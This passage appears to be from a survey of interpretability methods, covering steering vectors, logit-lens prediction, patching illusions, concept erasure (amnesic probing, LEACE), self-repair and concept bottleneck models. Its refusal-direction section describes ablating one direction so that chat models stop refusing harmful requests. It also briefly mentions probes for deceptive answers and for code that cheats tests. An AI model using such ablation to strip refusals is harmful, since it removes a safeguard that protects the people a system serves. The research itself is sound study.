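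They measured the effective number of directions a model is sensitive to as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the sensitivities along perpendicular directions. This number is 10 if the model is equally sensitive to ten directions and to no others, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The medians ranged from 23 for Qwen to 47 for Llama, or about 1 percent of an activation's dimensions, so pushing an activation in an arbitrary direction usually has little effect. The sensitive directions also differed from one context to the next. Mean differences had 90 percent more capacity than random directions, but probes had only 38 percent more, which helps explain why probes steer poorly.

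The way the rest of the network responds limits what an edit can do, even along a well-chosen direction. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability that an edit added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 percent. This was also true of random directions, so the limit comes mostly from the context. Stronger edits could promote less likely tokens in some models, but they made the writing worse.

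Alignment is a more serious problem for a concept basis, which normally has one fixed direction per concept. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for the same concept in several contexts. In most of the models, the cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.2 even in late layers. A direction borrowed from another context kept at most 40 percent of the alignment of the best direction for the current context, and less than 10 percent in early layers. A fixed direction is therefore a compromise between contexts and may work badly in any particular context.

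The token with the highest capacity isn't always the best one to edit. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token had the highest capacity, but the direction for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". By the formula, editing that earlier word would raise the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as editing the last token.

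Adding a direction can fall short even when the right location is known. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a small model that answered questions about causes by following misleading correlations. Copying activations from another run at selected layers and tokens restored 89 percent of the missing behaviour on average. Adding a direction at the same place reduced the model's bias only from 0.38 to 0.26, against a target of 0.08. Xun concludes that no linear direction at that place would suffice, but tried only two strengths, and the stronger one worked better.

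### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

If probes steer badly because they rely on directions that have no effect on the later layers, excluding those directions should help. To build what they call a causal probe, Shafran and Geva averaged the sensitivity measurements over a concept's training texts and kept the 128 most sensitive directions. They then trained an ordinary linear probe, projecting its weights back onto the space spanned by these directions after every training step.

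The steering score is the harmonic mean of two ratings, one for expressing the concept and one for fluency. Causal probes improved the median score by 118 percent for Gemma, 57 percent for Qwen, 23 percent for Mistral and 17 percent for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Much of what a standard probe learns is evidently useful for detection but not for control.

Causal probes often steered about as well as mean differences, so they are not clearly better for steering alone. Their advantage is that the same vector can both detect a concept and steer reasonably well. Sadeghi and Becker's directions between the best probe and the mean difference offer a similar compromise, but they depend only on how activations vary and don't require derivatives of the later layers.

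### When the output vectors can read the answer

Taking derivatives through the rest of a model uses a lot of compute. The logit lens uses less to estimate what the later layers will do. It multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output vectors, skipping the layers in between, and ranks the tokens by the resulting scores.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa tested whether this readout predicts steering. The readability score was the share of prompts for which the lens ranked the correct answer first. To steer, Billa took the difference in mean activation between prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers, added it to the activations on the other prompts, and measured how much likelier the chosen answer became. Across 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, a family's highest readability score across layers had a rank correlation of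 0.86 to 0.91 with its strongest steering effect, depending on the model.

The lens also identified layers where an edit would change the model's output. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, a "Paris" direction made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but it had no effect at layer 13. A trained probe's accuracy did not help choose a layer, because it was over 93 percent at every one.

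Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens could not read and steering could not change. When Billa excluded families with very low readability, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in two Qwen models and Llama-8B. Gender was one exception to the correlation. The lens read it correctly in half of the prompts, yet steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the probability had little room to rise because it was already about 0.4. Unless that average hides many prompts near 0 or 1, low capacity is a likelier explanation, because responsiveness is almost at its maximum at 0.4.

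In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found cases where steering works but the lens fails. Nadaf steered with function vectors, each the mean difference between activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. The 12 tasks included naming a country's capital and forming a plural, and the six models were versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Nadaf added each vector to prompts without examples and counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 percent. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the correct token in the top ten for more than 10 percent of the prompts.

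| 72 combinations of task and model | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In the most striking case, a vector added at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B let the model name capitals with 88 percent accuracy, while the lens never recovered the answer for more than 5.6 percent of the prompts. A nonlinear probe, checked against a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had succeeded. None of the decoders Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

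Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the vectors. Billa's vector pushes every prompt towards one answer, such as "Paris". A function vector makes the model carry out a task, so the later layers must still compute the answer for each country. Decoding function vectors with the output vectors gives mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks with over 90 percent accuracy. The logit lens replaces J in Shafran and Geva's formula with the output vectors alone. This is a reasonable approximation close to the output, where Billa's edits worked, but a poor one in the early layers, where Nadaf's did.

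Nadaf's two measures also differ in strictness. For most tasks, steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but the lens succeeds only if it finds the answer's first token immediately. A reply such as "the city of Paris" could count as a success for steering and a failure for the lens, so some of the gaps between the two may be smaller than they look.

The results do conflict over Billa's advice to expect negligible effects from mean differences if the lens score stays below 5 percent in every layer. On a task that asks for the first letter of a word, the lens placed the answer in its top ten tokens for only 4.7 percent of prompts in a Llama model, but steering reached 96 percent accuracy. A poor lens score is therefore a reason to doubt a direction for a particular answer, but not to rule out steering in general.

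### Edits that open an unused pathway

As the toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x) showed, an edit can have the intended effect by a route the network doesn't normally use. The general construction by Makelov and colleagues combines two perpendicular directions of length 1. Activations for inputs A and B differ along the disconnected direction, d, but the next weights, W, ignore it, so Wd = 0. Activations don't differ along the dormant direction, m, but changing them would affect the output. Suppose we copy the component along v = (d + m)/√2 from A into B:

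a′ = a_B + [v·(a_A − a_B)]v

Since A and B have the same component along m, the bracket equals d·(a_A − a_B)/√2. Multiplying by W then removes the part of v that lies along d and leaves

Wa′ = Wa_B + ½[d·(a_A − a_B)]Wm

The difference along d, which normally doesn't affect the network's output, now determines how far the activation moves along m, which is normally inactive. Copying the component along d alone or along m alone would have had no effect on the output.

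The MLP layers in GPT-2 Small reduce 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so they ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. To test the direction that had seemed to control which name the model chose, Makelov and colleagues removed its ignored part and patched again. They ran the same comparison for a direction in the residual stream. The table gives the reduction in the model's margin for the correct name. Values above 100 percent mean that on average the model preferred the wrong name.

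| Location | Learned direction | Without the ignored part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect of the edit in the MLP layer came from the ignored part, but this was not true of the edit in the residual stream. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later layer, so for that test the researchers removed what three attention heads important for choosing the name could not read. They could even find a stronger direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random ones, which erased anything the layer had learned about names.

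Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. Activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, so a faithful direction may well have a component with no effect, as (1, 1) does in the two-number network.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the third unit of the toy network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that copying along this part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they omit the rescaling to length 1 that the patching formula requires. They expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect, but it gives an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the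 test after rescaling, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The toy network has only one output number, so it can't show whether the test works.

Their criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The edit that produced the 46.7 percent reduction flipped only 4.2 percent of the model's answers. A model that lowered its probability for the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would show a reduction of about 50 percent without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a large shift from one of them matters. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair, so each direction may simply have been fitted to produce one answer. Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that flipped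 at least 70 percent of answers.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) extends the idea of a dormant direction to "hidden pathways", which can be single units, directions or groups of components. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models, without changing the models' behavior on the test prompts, to see how often trained edits work through them. In a task about gender, when directions trained to change the output succeeded, they worked mainly through the planted pathways 81 to 100 percent of the time.

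In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on units operating outside their normal range. This is encouraging, but Liu could detect only pathways that show up in individual units. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a learned edit can activate a dormant direction without being larger than natural differences between activations, so a pathway spread thinly over many units might go undetected.

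### Edits that move other concepts

An edit can also change several other concepts along with its target. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences in which they varied voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they knew each concept's value. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten features. By such measures, the SAEs had separated the concepts well.

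The researchers then chose the feature with the strongest estimated influence on each concept value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest normal score. Probes on the last layer measured the effect on all the concepts. The selectivity score divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in the values of other concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 for nearly all the dictionaries. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one, though this sum covers several values and each may have changed less than the target. Some features were much more selective, but a researcher could not have identified these by looking at what activated them.

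When Mueller and colleagues edited two features together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.93). This doesn't show that the features are independent, because effects can add perfectly even when each edit changes more than one concept. For example, one edit might move sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, another might move sentiment by 1 and tense by 3, and the two together might move sentiment by 3 and tense by 4.

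It is uncertain how large an edit's side effects are in ordinary use, because the study used four concepts, artificial sentences and very strong edits. It also measured the effects with probes, which can respond to changes that never reach the output. The study still shows that a feature's name and pattern of activity don't reveal its side effects, so a person who wants to change one concept has to measure the effects on others as well.

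### Decoders that can fit any explanation

The edits described so far use linear decoders, which can only add directions together. Nonlinear decoders could handle concepts that no single direction represents, but a flexible enough decoder can make almost any explanation appear correct.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An invertible map converts an activation into a list of variables, one or more of which stand for a step of the algorithm. The researcher replaces the value of that step with its value for another input, converts the list back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange accuracy is how often the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. The map is an encoder, and its inverse is a write-back decoder with no reconstruction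 error.

They proved that a map with perfect interchange accuracy exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce every possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the layers.
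- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an activation that preserves the whole input contains all the information an unrestricted map needs to carry out the algorithm itself. The map can then select an activation that makes the network produce the desired answer, so a perfect score would reflect the map's own calculations.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on the task of choosing between two names and tested them on new examples. Flexible nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random, untrained weights. They also closely matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to solve the task. Linear maps approached 100 percent only on a fully trained model that had learned the task. In a separate experiment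 with a small network, the nonlinear maps failed to fit one algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited flexibility.

Requiring linear maps avoids this problem but may miss concepts that a network represents nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports nonlinear representations in small networks, but no known case in a pretrained large language model where a nonlinear representation carried a causal variable. Linearity isn't a complete safeguard, though. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps, more flexible than rotations, that imitated a variable by linking unrelated features. In one example, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

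Sutter and colleagues compare their dilemma to the older debate about probes that learn the task by themselves, and similar precautions make sense here. A researcher can fit the same kind of decoder to an untrained copy of the network. If edits work equally well there, their success is not evidence about anything the network learned. This check is especially important when the decoder is itself a language model, like the one that turned edited descriptions back into activations of Claude, because it is far more flexible than a table of directions.

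## Removing a concept to test whether the model uses it

A successful edit shows that a concept can steer a network, but the network may not use that concept when its activations are left unedited. Removing the concept tests this more directly, because a network that relies on the concept for a task should give different answers once its activations no longer contain it. It is difficult, however, to remove the whole concept without removing anything else.

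### Projecting out a direction

The simplest removal is the ablation formula given earlier. For an activation h and a vector v of length 1, such as a rescaled mean difference, it becomes

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Suppose h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·h = 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6, so we subtract 2.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and get h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The new activation has no component along v, since 0.6·1.44 − 0.8·1.08 = 0, and its component at right angles to v is unchanged.

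Zero isn't always a neutral value. If v·h averages 5 on inputs with the concept and 3 on inputs without it, setting it to 0 moves it far below the average for the second group. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place removals on a scale where +1 is an input's normal value, −1 is the value for a matched input of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. For a typical input with the concept in this example, setting v·h to 0 gives a value of −4 on the scale, and setting it to 4 gives a value of 0.

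Projecting out a direction can also damage the output of a network that never used that direction. In the toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x), removing the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x). The output drops from x to 0 because the edit makes the dormant second unit nonzero.

The opposite problem is that one projection often fails to remove all of the concept. In the two-entry example used earlier to compare probes with mean differences, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.95. After we project out its direction, a new probe still reaches about 0.63.

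### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and compare its output with the original.

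They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in its input. This accuracy was 94 percent before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
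|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that the remaining computation doesn't depend on. Earlier layers may still depend on it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers.

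The damage also rises with the number of directions removed, with the properties in exactly the same order on both measures. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much harm. With this control, the evidence is much stronger for parts of speech than for grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues avoid ranking the properties by importance.

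BERT's mistakes also suggest that the method removed part-of-speech information as intended. When BERT predicted hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

### LEACE: removing only what linear probes can read

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes a concept from activations in one step. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations with a lower expected loss than one that makes the same prediction for every input. This holds for all convex losses, including the one used in logistic regression.

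The method requires the average activation to be the same for every value of the concept. No linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so for a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class average never raises the expected loss. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes every activation identical, and the classifier can only make a constant guess. The paper also proves the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

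Many edits can make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)]Δμ

where μ is the overall average activation, Δμ is the mean difference and w is the best linear probe. The probe determines how much to subtract, and the mean difference determines the direction.

In the two-entry example, Δμ = (1, 0) and w is proportional to (1, −0.9). If we measure both entries from their overall averages, LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.9h₂, h₂), replacing the first entry with its predicted value given the second. Projecting out the mean difference gives (0, h₂), which also satisfies the condition but changes the activations more. If the two classes are equally common, the average squared change is 1.25 for the projection and 0.44 for LEACE.

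Removing fewer dimensions can change the conclusion of an experiment. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech, comparing an iterative removal method with its own. After 20 rounds, the iterative method had removed 360 dimensions and the concept was still partly readable, while the LEACE method removed 17. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Much of the damage at layer 6 may therefore have come from removing information other than part of speech.

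The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear functions of the activation, which the later layers of a network compute. Suppose one entry of the activation is always 0 without the concept and equally often −1 and 1 with it. Its average is 0 in both cases, but its square always distinguishes them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative when measured by AUROC. For example, if the entry is still 0 without the concept, but with it is 1 in 90 percent of cases and −9 in the rest, both averages are 0. Yet the entry ranks an example with the concept above one without it 90 percent of the time.

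### Completeness and selectivity

A valid removal must be complete (it removes all of the concept) and selective (it leaves everything else alone). If the removal is incomplete, the model can still use what is left, so an important concept can seem unimportant. An unimportant concept can seem important if the model loses other information along with it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both properties with separately trained probes. (Their selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which was computed from control tasks.) BERT had to choose a verb for sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. The researchers removed the subject's number and checked whether the probes could still read the number of the nearest noun.

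For a property with two values, completeness is 1 − 2d, where d is the distance between the probe's output and a 50/50 split. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after the removal, d is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity is 1 − c/m, where c is the change in the other probe's output and m is the largest change possible. If that output moves from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

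At BERT's last layer, iterative removal had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method that used the same classifiers to push each activation towards the opposite grammatical number, rather than erase number, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a value is a more reliable test than removing it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later used the same measures on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and a newer editing method also reached perfect completeness.

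The completeness measure may account for part of the gap. As Canby and colleagues acknowledge, every subject in an English sentence has a number, so their probes had never received activations like the ones that removal produces. Given such activations, a probe might assign a high probability to singular or plural at random. If that probability were 0.9, completeness would be only 0.2 even though no information about the subject's number remained.

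### When later layers compensate

Removing a concept at one layer may leave the behaviour unchanged because later layers restore the concept. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still predict it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. When they removed it in the second half of the network, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

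*LEACE* deals with this by removing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each removal to activations that the earlier removals have already changed. For parts of speech, this raised the prediction error of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A baseline that uses only token frequencies has an error of 2.66. Losing parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than this baseline, so the edits probably also disrupted other computations in Pythia.

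Other components can also take over the function of a part that a researcher removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla as it completed factual sentences. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less.

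In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed, though the amount varies greatly from token to token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later computation has made up for the other 0.3.

They attribute perhaps 30 percent of this compensation to normalisation, which divides the activation by its overall size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the rescaling multiplies the rest by 1.02. The new logit is 9.5·1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

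Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation is already present before the removal. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the answer. For 68 directions, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only after a loss, although the study covers a single task with a one-word answer. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

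The meaning of a small drop depends on its cause. If a neuron adds 5 to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts 40 percent of that, removing the first lowers the score by 3. This accurately measures the neuron's net effect but not its direct contribution, which is 5. A backup is more misleading, because the model can use a concept and still produce the same output without it. If the output is the larger of a₁ and a₂, and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

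### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. Their truth probe for Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20, on statements that the model judged under an instruction to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways:

- By alignment, |w·d|, where w is the probe and d is the feature's decoder direction.
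- By how strongly a small change in the feature's score changes the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. This is well above the 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance, but most of the features the probe weights heavily are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

Removing 54 features shared by both rankings flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, as reported earlier, and removing 16 flipped 13 percent. The next table compares removing sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs, with removing the probe's whole direction.

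| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

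Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. The features in the second row were selected by how active they are as well as by their alignment, and removing them flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. This complicates the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, because information from the probe can help identify features that affect the model's answers, even though ranking features by alignment alone failed.

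The shared features had a smaller advantage on statements that the researchers had not used to choose them. On these statements, removing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0 percent for random features.

An edit might also flip answers by making the model incoherent. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this and found that the edited model still always answered "True" or "False". Removing the shared features also changed next-token probabilities only modestly. These results rule out incoherence, but a model that always answered "False" would also pass the first check.

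In a test with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, but the flip rates also differed: about 12 percent of the "True" answers flipped, against 4 percent of the "False" ones. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the removal did not make the model honest. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features provide evidence for "True", and without it the model leans towards "False". But features that simply promote the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

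The main results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one probe. The SAE's reconstruction was also imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations. Reconstruction was a much greater problem for a second probe, which detected code written to cheat visible tests, because 74 percent of that probe's signal was in the reconstruction error. Removing features changed about a third of this probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original ones. An SAE can't show which features matter to a probe if most of the probe's signal lies outside the SAE's dictionary.

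### Brackets and counting

Such results are easier to check in small networks trained on artificial tasks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Probes could read the depth (how many brackets are open) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

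Removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing eight directions for distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Random directions are a harsh control here because the activations have only 64 entries and must also represent the type of bracket. By contrast, accuracy fell by about 97 points when the researchers stopped the second layer's attention from reaching the correct opening bracket, and by 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

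Depth and distance may still matter earlier in the computation. The researchers trained these probes on activations from the last layer, after attention had found the matching bracket. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the correct bracket fell sharply. Removing the direction for the matching bracket from the activation did far less damage than blocking attention to that bracket, so the large gap between the interventions is partly due to the method of removal, not just the concept removed.

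In a second task, models had to match a verb to its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

Huang and Chang found the same mismatch without removing directions, in a vision transformer they trained to count shapes. Its object patches affected the answer in layers where probes read the total poorly, but not in layers where probes read it well. The model gives its answer from a summary token. Probes could read the total from this token with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token with one from another image changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention keeps writing new information into the token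 until then, which would overwrite the replacement.

Their experiments also show that an activation can affect the answer without precisely representing the total number of objects. Copying a rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into an image with one raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. They tested 20 pairs of images, with one model and one artificial task.

### The refusal direction

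Removal shows that refusal in chat models depends strongly on a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed this direction as the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They projected it out at every layer and token, which left later layers little opportunity to restore it. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

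*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds that their directions differ, so the result above doesn't mean that refusal has only one direction. Steering along any of these directions had similar effects on how often a model refused, but some components of refusal remained after ablation. The paper's SAE analysis suggests that the kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each kind.

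*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can still represent a request as harmful after an intervention has stopped it from refusing. Removing the refusal direction therefore shows that the model's refusals depend on it, but not that the model can no longer recognise harmful requests.

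## Models built to decide through named concepts

Ablation tests whether an existing network uses a concept, but the result can be uncertain because the network may keep a second copy of the information. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this problem because it computes its output only from the scores of concepts that its developers chose in advance.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary image classifier into a CBM. They gave one layer exactly one unit per concept and added a loss that trains each unit to match human labels for its concept. There are three ways to train the encoder, which computes the scores from the image, and the label head, which computes the output from them:

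- In independent training, the label head learns from the human concept labels and never sees the encoder's scores until the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label head then learns from its scores.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept losses. If λ is small, the model can distort the concept scores to improve its labels.

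Koh and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species from photos, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error on X-rays (RMSE) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
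| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The concept bottleneck models predicted the bird concepts with about 3 percent error, compared with about 9 percent for linear probes on the ordinary network.

However, the researchers gave every photo of a bird species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. An encoder can therefore learn to score "black wings" by recognising a crow, even when the wings are hidden, which reverses the intended order of the computation.

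### Correcting a concept score

Suppose a linear label head grades knee X-rays with the formula

result = 2·(bone spur) + 3·(narrow joint space) + 1·(calcification) − 3

and calls the arthritis severe if the result is positive. A radiologist sees that the joint space is normal and changes that score to 0.

| | Bone spur | Narrow joint space | Calcification | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
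| Before | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.1 − 3 = 1.3 | severe |
| After | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 + 0 + 0.1 − 3 = −1.1 | not severe |

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing scores with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped considerably with birds, but only after several groups of concepts had been corrected. These simulations assume the person never makes a mistake, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

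The benefit of correcting concepts also depends on the training method. Independent training gave the best results once all the concepts were correct, because the label head had learned from correct values. In a joint model with a very small λ, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. In the X-ray model, corrections helped less when a linear label head replaced the nonlinear one, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result, but it shows that a model can predict concepts and labels accurately without responding well to corrections.

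### What the design guarantees

In the example, lowering the joint-space score by 0.8 had to lower the result by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The label head receives only the concept scores, so no backup copy of the concept could offset the change. A CBM's output therefore depends on its scores by construction, whereas in an ordinary network researchers have to establish this dependence by experiment.

This guarantee covers the scores taken together, so a single concept may still be irrelevant, for instance because its weight in the label head is 0. The design also does not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after, because the encoder is an ordinary neural network. If we trained a CBM on the earlier dataset of mostly white cats and mostly black dogs, its "cat" score might respond to white fur, and the output would then depend on fur colour by construction.

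A bottleneck can make a model rely less on such accidental associations. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of background in training and a different type in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 percent of the test birds, while the CBMs misidentified 48 to 50 percent. A concept such as "red wings" occurs in several species and so appears against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. The researchers caution that another set of concepts might not have helped.

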